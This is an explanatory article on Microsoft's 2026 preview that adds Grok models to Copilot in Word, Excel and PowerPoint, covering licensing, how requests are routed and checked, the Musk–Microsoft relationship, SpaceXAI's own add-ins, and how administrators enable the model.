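# Grok in Microsoft Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint

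## What are Copilot and Grok, and who makes them?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations. It works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs. Grok is a family of AI models from Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI until July 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. The company's chatbot on the social network X is also named Grok. On 12 September 2026, Microsoft began a preview that lets some business customers run Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on Grok. Until then, they could choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

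### Models and assistants

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large number of written examples. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer a question, summarise a report or write a spreadsheet formula.

GPT, Claude and Grok are models in this sense, and Copilot is the product around them. When someone in Word asks Copilot to shorten a memo, Copilot sends the model the request, relevant material (here, the open memo) and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's request. The model returns text, and Copilot turns that text into an edit, a chart or a slide.

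Supplying a model with relevant material is called grounding, and it accounts for much of the difference between Copilot and a public chatbot. Copilot can draw on the emails, chats, documents and meetings that a customer already keeps with Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. Microsoft calls the layer that provides this material Work IQ.

Because the layers are separate, Microsoft can swap the model and keep everything else. On the company's earnings call of 29 July 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella said that the surrounding software, the memory and the business context are all separate from any one model family, so that "every model is substitutable" (transcript in Microsoft, 2026). This also means that Grok can behave quite differently in Word and on X, since each product gives the model its own instructions and material.

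### What Copilot does, and who buys it

In Word, Copilot drafts documents, suggests edits and summarises text. In Excel it analyses data and creates charts, and in PowerPoint it writes outlines and recommends images or layouts. The licence also covers email drafting in Outlook and meeting recaps in Teams.

A user can open Copilot from within Word, or start in the Copilot app, which now has Word, Excel and PowerPoint built in. The second arrangement is called Office in Copilot, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reported its general release at Ignite, Microsoft's November conference. It is easy to confuse with Copilot in the ordinary Office programs, but the licences differ. Since 1 December 2026 an organisation can buy Copilot without any Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot*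 (2026). That purchase includes Office in Copilot, but using Copilot inside the ordinary Word, Excel and PowerPoint still requires a Microsoft 365 licence. The Grok preview began in the ordinary programs.

On the July call, Nadella said that NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and that the bank HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats, or single-user licences. Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Wells Fargo were among the companies that had each bought at least 60,000 seats.

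Microsoft first published a total in January 2026, when it had 15 million paid Copilot seats (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By late April it had 20 million, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). In July Microsoft put the number at "over 30 million". This is still the latest figure, because on its October earnings call Microsoft gave only growth rates (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Daily users, for instance, had risen by nearly 50 percent in a quarter, but Microsoft did not disclose how many there were.

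In October, Redmond (2026) reported 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, so the 30 million Copilot licences covered roughly one in sixteen. The licence count excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat, a more limited assistant that comes free with eligible Microsoft 365 plans. Some paid seats may also go unused. Even fewer people can choose Grok, because Microsoft opened the preview only to customers in an early-access scheme.

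### What Copilot costs

The list price in the United States is $30 per user per month. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with software suppliers, gives that rate for an annual commitment paid up front, and $31.50 if it is paid monthly. Muchiri, in *Microsoft bietet Copilot jetzt separat an*, reported the same $30 price for the licence that Microsoft began selling separately in December. Organisations with up to 300 seats can buy a cheaper version, Copilot Business.

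| Licence | US price per user per month | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 | Annual commitment | Redress Compliance |
| Copilot Business | $21, or $18 on promotion | Up to 300 seats; promotion ends 31 December 2026 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $23.50 | Includes the Office programs | Microsoft |
| Microsoft 365 Business Premium with Copilot | $32 | Adds advanced identity and access management | Microsoft |

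In April 2026 Directions on Microsoft described discounts of 20 to 40 percent off the $30 list price as the norm, which would bring a licence down to between $18 and $24. Microsoft no longer takes new orders for the old Copilot add-on to existing subscriptions, but customers who already have it can renew it or change the number of seats, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026).

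The licence fee covers chat and the use of Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft charges by usage for its more ambitious features, such as Cowork, to which a user hands a whole multi-step task, and Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, with some freedom to decide what to do next.)

### Other products with the Copilot name

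Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for other products. The consumer Copilot app is an assistant for private individuals, and Microsoft is now merging it with the version for work into a single app. Quickenden (2026) described the single app in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* when it was announced in September. GitHub Copilot helps programmers write software and had 50 million users in July 2026. Organisations use Copilot Studio to build their own agents.

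Developers who want a model without Copilot can get one through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud catalogue formerly named Azure AI Foundry. In July 2026, it held over 11,000 models, including Grok.

### Grok

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The stated goal was an AI that he described as "truth seeking" and having a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune's (2026) report on the company's merger with SpaceX. xAI released the first Grok to paying subscribers of X in November 2023.

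The tie to X has shaped Grok's reputation ever since. Users tag the chatbot under a post to ask whether a claim is true, and it replies in public. It can also read posts on X as people write them. Christian Buckley, who writes about Microsoft's workplace software, considers this both Grok's most distinctive strength and its biggest weakness in buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026). Live posts help with breaking news and public mood, but they mix sound reporting with satire, spam and falsehood. The product built around a model has to supply the live feed, so a company that adopts the Grok model does not automatically get access to live X posts.

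xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Microsoft's involvement began with Grok 3. At its Build conference in May 2025 the company announced that it would host that model in its own data centres for cloud customers, with the same guarantees as OpenAI's tools, according to Profit's *Microsoft adds AI rivals xAI, Meta to Azure model lineup* (2025). In February 2026 Grok 4.1 Fast, a quicker and cheaper variant, arrived in Copilot Studio, an addition that Microsoft announced in *More choice, more flexibility*.

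Grok 4.6 followed in August 2026, with an emphasis on coding, office work and long-running agents. GitHub Copilot offered it within days, according to Enterprise DNA, a data and AI training company. When Microsoft brought Grok to Word, Excel and PowerPoint in September, it had been selling Grok models to developers for more than a year.

Grok 4.7 came out in October 2026 with a context window of 500,000 tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens, and 500,000 tokens is enough for several long books. Grok 4.7 was the newest version that buckleyPLANET listed in mid-November.

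Grok's history also includes a scandal over sexualised deepfake images of women, for which some countries had blocked the chatbot by early February 2026.

### How xAI became SpaceXAI

The name change followed a series of mergers among Musk's companies. X and xAI combined in March 2025. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reports that the deal put the rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service, X and Grok under one owner.

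xAI kept its name for some months. In May 2026 Musk said it would cease to exist as a separate company. He announced no plan to shut down Grok, and Republic World expected the chatbot to continue under the new structure (*Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*). In July the company changed the name on its X account from xAI to SpaceXAI and showed a new logo. Its website and regulatory filings did not yet reflect the change when Free Press Journal reported it.

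Press accounts differ on what the new name applies to. Social Media Today described SpaceX itself as rebranding, but it also quoted Nikita Bier, X's head of product, who called SpaceXAI "a division of SpaceX". Bier's description better fits Musk's remark in May about xAI's products becoming "the AI products from SpaceX". If he is right, SpaceX remains the parent company, and SpaceXAI is the division that makes Grok.

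### GPT, Claude and the model picker

The other two model families available to Copilot users are OpenAI's GPT, the family behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models from the start, and Microsoft (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was adding Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and Microsoft has invested in both.

Users choose a model in the model picker, a menu in Copilot. Where Grok is available, the menu offers Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok. Spataro (2026) explained on Microsoft's behalf in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that under Auto, Copilot chooses a model for each request by weighing quality, speed and cost. Nadella said in October that 90 percent of Copilot queries used Auto. Microsoft also has its own models, called MAI, and one of them handles common tasks in Excel, although it isn't listed in the menu.

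Two months after the Grok preview began, Spataro, writing for all Copilot customers, listed OpenAI and Anthropic as the options they could select manually. According to buckleyPLANET, Grok appears only for a user "in the right tenant".

### Tenants, the Frontier program and subprocessors

A tenant is one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment, with its own users, data and settings. Administrators choose settings for their tenant, so employees of two companies can see different models in the same version of Word.

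The Frontier program is Microsoft's early-access scheme, which lets enrolled customers test Copilot features before general release. General release can follow soon after. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 Microsoft planned to bring Home, a new starting screen for Copilot, to Frontier customers "in the coming weeks". By 17 November, Home was generally available.

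Another developer's model can reach a Copilot user in two ways. Microsoft can run the model in its own data centres, as it committed to do with Grok 3 in 2025, or it can send the user's text to computers that the developer controls. In the second case, the developer may receive the text as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf under Microsoft's contract with the customer. Microsoft is then answerable for what happens to the text. Alternatively, the developer may receive the text under its own terms.

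## What did Microsoft announce in September 2026, and how did Elon Musk respond?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Microsoft announced that it was adding Grok models to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, starting with customers in the Frontier program. It called the step a preview and said it wanted feedback. Nadella welcomed Grok on X, and Musk shared the news with his followers the same day. Most Office users got nothing new that day, although some coverage suggested otherwise.

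### The posts of 12 September

Microsoft gave the details in "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok", a post on Tech Community, its customer blog and forum site. The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026), which closely paraphrases the post, appeared at 10:44 a.m. Seattle time, so Microsoft had probably published the post by then.

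Nadella's post on X was much shorter. *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot* (Mullick, 2026) quotes the words "More model choice" from it. *Microsoft incorpora los modelos de inteligencia artificial Grok a Copilot* (La Capital, 2026) carries a longer translation by the Spanish news agency EFE, in which Nadella says that more model options are coming to Copilot and welcomes Grok. In that version, he gives no reason for picking Grok and makes no claim about its quality.

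Musk shared the announcement with the message "Grok available in Microsoft Copilot". He had done so by early afternoon in Seattle, when El Día published an EFE story, *Microsoft integra la IA Grok de Elon Musk en Copilot* (2026), that mentioned his reaction. EFE wrote that Musk had celebrated the integration, but his message only restated the news.

Musk was more enthusiastic in a follow-up post. According to Mullick, he said Grok would make his Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations "10 times better" and called the improvement AI-powered. Mullick quotes only the words "10 times better", so it is hard to tell how seriously Musk meant them. Musk was predicting how his own files would improve, and Mullick mentions no test behind the number.

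A day earlier, Musk had been more critical of his company's work. He postponed the next version, Grok 4.7, saying it needed "a few more days to cook" (Quintet, 2026, *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). Musk wrote that the model still gave up too early on hard tasks it was able to do and did not check its work rigorously enough. He suspected that SpaceXAI had penalised long answers too heavily during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good output. These faults were in an unreleased model, so they are no evidence about the Grok that Copilot users received the next day. But both would matter a good deal in a spreadsheet, and Musk's remarks show that SpaceXAI was still working on them in the week of the announcement.

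### What Microsoft promised and what it left open

Microsoft said the preview would help it learn how customers use Grok for everyday work. According to Quintet's summary, Microsoft would extend Grok to other Copilot "experiences" only after weighing what customers thought of it, how much they used it and how well it suited the product. Experiences are the places where Copilot works, such as Word or the separate chat window, and the preview covered three of them.

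Microsoft had added SpaceXAI to its public list of subprocessors, and Grok stayed off unless an organisation switched it on. In the post, Microsoft also said that administrators would keep control over the data that SpaceXAI's models process. It excluded customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) during the preview.

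Microsoft said it puts models through testing, safety validation and "Responsible AI" reviews, its internal checks for harmful behaviour, before customers get them. This describes its general procedure, and the coverage mentions no test results for Grok.

None of the reports includes a date for general release, the payment terms between Microsoft and SpaceXAI, or the version of Grok customers would get. Microsoft named "Grok 4.1 Fast" in the title of its February post about Copilot Studio, but in September it referred only to "Grok models". Grok 4.6 was the newest release at the time, but Copilot may not have used it. Published test scores are for particular versions, so it is unclear which ones apply to the preview.

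Writers covering the announcement disagreed about what would come next. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* told readers to expect general support in the future. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*, Shintaku (2026) wrote of an "intent" to make the models available more broadly. Shintaku blogs under the heading "Microsoft California" and calls Microsoft "we", so this may reflect what the company's staff expected. In *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot*, Quickenden (2026) assumed that British and European customers would only have to wait "a little longer".

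All three went somewhat further than the commitment that Quintet and The News International reported. Microsoft could also expand Grok in two different ways. It could bring Grok to more parts of Copilot, a decision it tied to feedback and usage, or it could offer Grok to customers outside the Frontier program. The phrase "starting with" Frontier customers suggests that Microsoft had the second in mind, but it is not a promise.

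### A preview that looked like a launch

A student with an ordinary Office subscription could not choose Grok, but a reader who saw only the headlines on 12 September could easily have concluded that everyone with Word could. The News International said in its sub-headline that "users" would be able to reach Grok while writing documents and building presentations, though it mentioned the Frontier program in its first sentence. Mullick also mentioned the program, but later described Grok as being inside applications that "businesses, students and professionals" use every day, which describes the users of Word and Excel rather than the people who could choose Grok. Musk mentioned no limits in his own message.

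Shintaku was blunter about the Frontier requirement: "If you don't know what this is, you're not going to see these models." Besides enrolling in Frontier, a user needed a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and an administrator who had turned the setting on. Microsoft was releasing the option in phases, so Quickenden warned on 17 September that eligible customers might not see it straight away.

Two older products added to the confusion. In July 2026 SpaceXAI released its own Grok plug-in for Excel, which Hale (2026) covered for the technology site TechRadar in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*. Someone who saw Grok in Excel that summer was looking at that plug-in, not at Copilot. Microsoft also had a help page called "Connect to SpaceXAI models", but Shintaku pointed out that it was more than six months old and dealt with Copilot Studio, the tool for building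 agents.

Microsoft and Quintet called Grok's developer SpaceXAI, while EFE and Windows Central still used its old name, xAI.

### Musk and Microsoft before the preview

Musk's welcome was friendly compared with his past treatment of Microsoft, which he had often mocked in public. Much of the conflict goes back to OpenAI, which Musk helped found in 2015 and later left. Microsoft became its main backer, investing about $13 billion from 2019 onwards, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stocktwits' *Microsoft Taps Elon Musk-Led xAI’s Grok To Diversify AI Stack*. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that it had abandoned its founding purpose as a non-profit working for the public good, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant.

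The suit did not stop the two companies from doing business. On 19 May 2025, at Microsoft's Build developer conference in Seattle, Musk appeared in a recorded video conversation with Nadella to announce that Grok was coming to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In *Elon Musk is suing Microsoft*, O'Brien (2025) of the Associated Press noted the oddity of the occasion and called the appearance friendly. Nadella said he was excited to launch Grok on Azure, and Musk asked developers to tell xAI "where are we wrong" and how it could improve.

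At that point, Microsoft offered 1,900 models from itself and its partners, according to Axios' *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025), so hosting Grok committed it to little. Putting Grok in Copilot's menu beside two other model families was a much more visible endorsement.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than three months after Build, and Nadella announced on X that Microsoft was bringing it to Copilot and other products. Musk mocked his new partner, replying, "OpenAI is going to eat Microsoft alive." GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, wrote that Nadella took this in stride. Storyboard18 printed Nadella's full answer, which began, "People have been trying for 50 years and that's the fun of it!" He added that each day brought a chance to "innovate, partner, and compete", and that he was looking forward to Grok 5.

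Musk also claimed that Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4, had already been smarter two weeks before GPT-5's release than GPT-5 was at release. He said xAI planned to release Grok 5 before the end of 2025, but in September 2026 the company was still preparing Grok 4.7. That record is a reason to treat "10 times better" as promotion until someone has tested it.

Later in August 2025 Musk announced Macrohard, an xAI project to build a software company run entirely by AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft, but Musk said the project was real. He reasoned that companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, so AI should in principle be able to simulate them. Macrohard, if it worked, would threaten much more of Microsoft's business than a rival chatbot does.

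Within weeks the tone was cordial again. Shanthi M (2025) reported in *Elon Musk Thanks Satya Nadella As Microsoft Welcomes xAI’s Grok 4 Model* that on 29 September 2025 Nadella posted "Welcome Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry!" and Musk answered "Thanks Satya". Their exchange in September 2026 was similar, with a short welcome from Nadella and a short acknowledgement from Musk. Such posts are a poor guide to how the companies get on, because Musk had been polite when Microsoft was distributing his models and scornful when it was promoting OpenAI's. The companies were also competitors as well as partners. In July 2026, less than two months before its models appeared in Microsoft's assistant, SpaceXAI was offering Excel users its own assistant through a plug-in.

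### What each company gained

Microsoft immediately gained a third outside model family to offer in Copilot, along with information about how customers use it. Windows Central suggested that an extra supplier also gives Copilot a fallback if another has an outage. That is plausible, but administrators must first switch the model on, so it can only serve as a backup for organisations that have done so. Mullick argued that the addition could strengthen Microsoft's position as a place where customers can use competing models.

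SpaceXAI's Grok became a menu option in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and SpaceXAI became a subprocessor under Microsoft's contracts. Companies that already buy Copilot could now try Grok without buying a separate product from Musk. Mullick expected this to bring Grok "a much wider workplace audience".

In September 2026 that was still a forecast, because the preview was open to only some Copilot customers. Grok's share of the work also depends heavily on how often Auto, which handles most requests, selects it. The revenue is even harder to estimate, because the coverage doesn't include a price per request or a minimum payment from Microsoft.

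## How does Grok work inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint?

When a user picks Grok in Excel, Copilot still collects the data and adds Microsoft's instructions, Grok reads the request and works out a reply, and Copilot then edits the file. Microsoft has described this process in some detail for Copilot in general but has published very little about Grok's place in it, so much of what follows is inference from how Copilot runs other models. Claude is the closest comparison, because Microsoft also added it as a subprocessor's model, and Shintaku reports that administrators control both with the same type of switch.

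### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales manager has an Excel table of 6,000 orders, each with a date, region and amount. The manager opens the Copilot pane and types, "Summarise this year's sales by quarter and region on a new sheet, and add a chart."

Before sending the request, the manager can choose a model. The model picker is in the upper-left corner of the pane and starts on Auto, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips*. Word's menu was harder to find before Grok arrived. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* described it as being under the three dots in Copilot's side pane. A picture in Anderson (2026), *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold*, shows the newer menu, with Auto, GPT, Claude and Grok in a single list. In late November 2026, Microsoft's Excel help page still mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a user without access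 to the preview could read it without learning that Grok was an option.

The request then goes to Copilot's orchestrator, the software that coordinates each step. It starts with grounding, for which Microsoft lists three main sources: the user's work data, the public web, and anything the user attaches. Copilot reaches the work data through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to a tenant's data. For the sales summary, the open table matters most. If the manager had asked for a comparison with the annual plan, Copilot could have looked for the plan too.

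Copilot can use only content that the manager has permission to open, according to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture. If the annual plan is in a folder the manager can't open, Copilot can't pass its figures to any model. Microsoft doesn't specify there how much of a 6,000-row table Copilot sends.

According to Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works*, the orchestrator next combines the request with Microsoft's system prompt, which the user never sees. Copilot sends the request, the system prompt and the data to the model over an encrypted connection. If the manager has chosen Grok, all three go to SpaceXAI, which handles them on Microsoft's behalf.

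The model's reply has to contain a short summary for the manager and enough detail for Copilot to build the new sheet. Before anything appears in the workbook, Copilot may consult Microsoft Graph again, and it runs responsible AI checks and reviews for security, compliance and privacy, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Microsoft 365 Copilot works*. The last step is "command generation". Microsoft doesn't explain the term there, but it presumably means turning the reply into actions that the program can carry out, which here would be creating a sheet, filling the cells and inserting a chart.

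Safety checks also run earlier in the process. Copilot Chat uses the same orchestrator, and Microsoft says that there it coordinates these checks throughout and logs each exchange so the organisation can audit it later.

Finally, Copilot edits the workbook. Multi-step edits became generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April 2026, Datta reports in *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Such an edit may well involve several calls to the model, for example one to plan the sheet and another to correct a formula that returned an error.

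Copilot changes the file directly, so the manager may want to turn autosave off before experimenting. The manager can also undo the changes or go back to an earlier version. Whichever model did the work, it is worth clicking on a few of the new totals to see whether they are formulas. If a cell contains a formula that adds up the orders, Excel has done the arithmetic, and the total will change when the table does. If it contains only a number, the model may have worked out the total itself, and a mistake is harder to spot.

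### What changes when the user switches from GPT to Grok

If the manager repeats the request with Grok instead of GPT, most of the process should stay the same. The table shows how good the evidence is for each step.

| Step | Evidence for Grok | Effect of switching from GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks a model | Direct: Grok is in the menu | A different menu entry |
| Copilot gathers data | Inferred from Copilot in general | Probably none |
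| Copilot adds the system prompt | Windows Central reports that Microsoft's prompts apply | Unclear, since Microsoft could adjust its wording for each model |
| The model writes a reply | Direct: SpaceXAI is a subprocessor for its models | A different model from a different company |
| Copilot checks the reply | Inferred from Copilot in general | Probably none |
| Copilot edits the file | Inferred from how Copilot edits with other models | Same program features, possibly different edits |

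Even when the models receive the same data, the manager would notice a difference, mainly in the choices that the prompt leaves open. "By quarter" could mean calendar quarters or quarters of a financial year that starts in July. One model might ask which the manager meant, while another might assume calendar quarters. The models might also choose different chart types or write a longer or shorter summary.

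Users can avoid some of these differences by giving an Excel workbook its own rules for Copilot. For example, a rule that the financial year starts in July should help with either model. A fair comparison of GPT and Grok requires trying each prompt more than once, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

Grok may be weak at generating commands. *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint*, written by a web developer who had used Grok 4.3 with the agent software OpenClaw, reports that it often passed a tool only some of the parameters it should have. In a spreadsheet, that could produce a chart that has no axis titles or leaves out a region. But this is one person's experience with an older version of Grok in different software, and Copilot may catch such errors before they reach the file.

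Switching from GPT to Grok also changes which company processes the request. Microsoft hosts some OpenAI models itself. Others, beginning with GPT-5.6, run on OpenAI's systems, with OpenAI as a subprocessor, according to Microsoft's *MC1422074* (2026), a notice to administrators. The switch can therefore move a request from Microsoft's hosting to an outside company, or from one outside company to another.

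Grok may not do all the work when a user selects it. According to Microsoft's overview of AI subprocessors, one model can write a draft and another can improve it in Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports. Microsoft also uses one of its own models for common tasks in Excel. It has not said whether choosing Grok turns off help from other models. If other models still help, a good or bad result would be weaker evidence about Grok than it seems.

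### How Auto chooses, and whether it can choose Grok

Auto handles most requests, so it matters more than the manual options. Microsoft has not published how Auto weighs quality, speed and cost, or which kinds of request it sends to each model.

According to Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Excel?*, Auto also decides how much time and effort to spend on a task. In another article, Office Watch suggests, without inside information, that Auto probably favours models that are faster and cheaper for Microsoft. The guess is reasonable because customers pay a fixed monthly fee for Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so each request sent to an expensive model reduces what Microsoft earns from the licence.

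If an administrator has turned Grok on, Auto can probably send it a request even when the user hasn't asked for Grok, although Microsoft has not confirmed this for the preview. If the organisation has left Grok off, Auto should not be able to use it. In its subprocessor overview, Microsoft says that once administrators enable an outside company's models, Copilot "might" use them in the features that support them. Windows Central likewise writes that after an administrator enables Grok, Copilot can pick the best model for a task automatically, or the user can pick GPT, Claude or Grok. Neither description rules out an Auto setting that chooses only between GPT and Claude.

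An organisation that wants to keep certain work away from Grok should therefore assume that Auto can select it, so telling employees not to choose Grok would not be enough. Telling them to select GPT would also be unreliable, at least in Excel, where Copilot returns to its default model when the user closes the program. For the same reason, people who prefer Grok have to select it again each time they open Excel.

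Even after the preview began, Grok could be handling a large share of an organisation's requests or almost none, depending on how Microsoft has set up Auto. Counting how often people choose Grok from the menu would miss any requests that Auto sends to it.

### Why Grok has a different tone on X

The jokes and rebellious manner that Grok is known for on X are unlikely to appear in Word. Windows Central says subprocessors' models work under Microsoft's system prompts and safeguards, so the replies will still be professional. Anderson gives the same reason and attributes it to Microsoft.

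The same model can write in a joking or businesslike tone, depending on its system prompt and the material it is given. A sales summary is based on a table of orders and a request for totals, whereas a reply on X may be based on a public argument.

A system prompt doesn't change the underlying model. It can make an answer sound more sober without making it more accurate, so a calm tone in Word is no evidence that Grok has the facts right. The prompt also doesn't guarantee that tone, because models sometimes fail to follow their instructions, and a user who asks Copilot for a funny leaving speech may well get one. Windows Central and Anderson explain what Microsoft's setup should do, but neither reports a test of how Grok writes in the preview.

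### Searching X, making images and the version of Grok

Microsoft has not announced X search for Grok in Copilot. The grounding sources it lists are work data, the web and attached content. Copilot Chat searches the web with Bing. If Copilot in Word and Excel does the same, a public X post that Bing has indexed could appear in an answer, whether the user selects Grok or GPT. A manager can't rely on selecting Grok to find out what customers on X are saying about a product this morning.

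There is no sign that Grok makes images in Copilot either. Excel draws the chart in the sales example from the numbers in the sheet. Office Watch's *Copilot Model Choices Explained* notes that PowerPoint has a separate menu for the model that makes pictures, so choosing Grok to write and arrange slides would not by itself make it the image model. Grok 4.1 Fast, the version Microsoft offers in Copilot Studio, is text-only, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026). Copilot in PowerPoint may use another version, so the preview could still have an image function, but Microsoft has not described one.

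SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) page advertises real-time search and image and video generation as features of the Grok product. (By October 2026 SpaceXAI was calling itself SpaceXSI on that page, though the legal entity was still SpaceXAI LLC.) These functions come from tools and other models that the company connects to its chatbot, and Microsoft decides which tools Grok gets in Copilot.

Microsoft has not disclosed which version of Grok runs in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, although it names the version in other products. Microsoft-owned GitHub began adding Grok 4.7 to GitHub Copilot on 21 September (GitHub, 2026), soon after the Office preview started. Office may use a different version, because GitHub Copilot is a separate product with its own list of models.

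In August, according to Office Watch, the menu in Excel listed specific versions, namely GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, along with Auto. The picture Anderson published in September shows only the names of the three families. This means Microsoft can switch to a newer version without changing the menu. Users get improvements automatically, but a company that tested Grok in September can't be sure it is using the same model in December.

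### How SpaceXAI's own add-ins differ

SpaceXAI also sells access to Grok through its own add-ins, which are extra software that users install inside Microsoft's programs. The company, then called xAI, released Grok for PowerPoint on 16 June 2026, about three months before the Copilot preview. It also has add-ins for Word, Excel and Outlook. The Outlook add-in can summarise email threads, draft replies and move messages. The Copilot preview doesn't cover Outlook or the general Copilot chat.

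The PowerPoint add-in opens a sidebar where the user talks to a Grok agent. According to SpaceXAI's listing in Microsoft's online marketplace, the agent can build a whole presentation, add slides to an existing one, search the web and update visuals. SpaceXAI's Word listing describes a similar sidebar that rewrites paragraphs, summarises long reports and creates tables. These sidebars look a lot like Copilot, so a user could easily confuse Grok with it.

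| | Grok in Copilot | SpaceXAI's PowerPoint add-in |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the assistant | Microsoft | SpaceXAI |
| What the user needs | A Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and access to the preview | A paid SuperGrok, SuperGrok Heavy, Grok Business or Grok Enterprise plan |
| Other models in the menu | GPT and Claude | None announced |
| Access to company files | Microsoft Graph, within the user's permissions | Connectors that the user sets up, for example to SharePoint or Google Drive |
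| X search | Not announced | Yes |
| Image generation | Not announced for Grok | Yes |

The add-in is free to install but needs one of the paid plans to work. A Copilot licence doesn't replace that plan, and a Grok subscription doesn't add Grok to Copilot's menu.

The add-in is the better choice for some jobs. For example, someone preparing slides on public reaction to a product launch could have it search X, make an illustration and put the results into the presentation. It can also use files from Google Drive, which helps people who keep some of their work outside Microsoft's services. Copilot is better when the task depends on material across Microsoft 365, or when the user wants to give the same request to GPT and Claude.

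The add-in works outside Copilot, so the steps Microsoft describes for Copilot's orchestrator, including its system prompt and its checks on the reply, do not apply. Users of the add-in deal with SpaceXAI directly, and the data terms Microsoft promises for Grok in Copilot do not automatically apply to the add-in.

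## Who can turn Grok on, and where does their data go?

A person can use Grok in Word, Excel or PowerPoint only if they have a paid Copilot licence and a place in the Frontier program, an administrator has switched Grok on, and their employer is outside most of Europe. Copilot then sends the person's requests to SpaceXAI under the employer's existing contract with Microsoft. Microsoft set these conditions in September 2026, and by early December there was no sign that it had loosened any of them.

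### The four conditions

Shintaku lists the first three conditions. The fourth comes from a sentence in Microsoft's announcement that Quickenden quotes.

1. The user has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Copilot Chat, the free assistant, is not enough.
2. The user or the organisation has enrolled in the Frontier program.
3. An administrator has enabled SpaceXAI as a subprocessor. This setting is off by default.
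4. The customer is outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the United Kingdom.

Most employees can influence only the second condition. Someone who joins Frontier individually still won't see Grok in the menu until an administrator acts. Shintaku names only the main licence, so a small firm with the cheaper Copilot Business should check that it qualifies before planning a trial.

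### How an administrator switches Grok on

Microsoft wrote its step-by-step instructions for Anthropic's models, before Grok arrived. They should work for Grok too, because Shintaku reports that Microsoft controls both with the same type of switch. Combined with a later notice about Claude in Word, they give this route:

1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where an organisation manages its subscription.
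2. Go to Copilot, then Settings, then View all.
3. Select "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors".
4. Under "Available subprocessors for your organization", choose SpaceXAI and select Enable.

An administrator may have to check two pages to find the third item. Microsoft's instructions for enabling Anthropic place it on a "Data access" page, but the instructions for disabling Anthropic place it on a "User access" page.

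The guidance also differs on who may change the setting. Microsoft's instructions require a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. The IT blog schneider.im assigns the same change for Claude to an AI Administrator, a narrower role. Many large companies have very few global administrators, so if one is required, the Copilot team may have to ask someone else to start a trial.

The switch covers the whole tenant, but a company doesn't have to give Grok to everyone. Microsoft said in a notice that, from late April 2026, administrators would be able to assign an outside model provider, such as Anthropic or xAI, to particular users or groups. When it published the notice, xAI's models were available only in Copilot Studio, so an administrator should confirm that the control also works for Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

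A company could sensibly start by turning Grok on for a small group that handles little confidential material, such as a team that prepares public presentations. Once the switch is on, Auto can probably choose Grok, so everyone in the group may be sending work to SpaceXAI, including people who never use the model picker.

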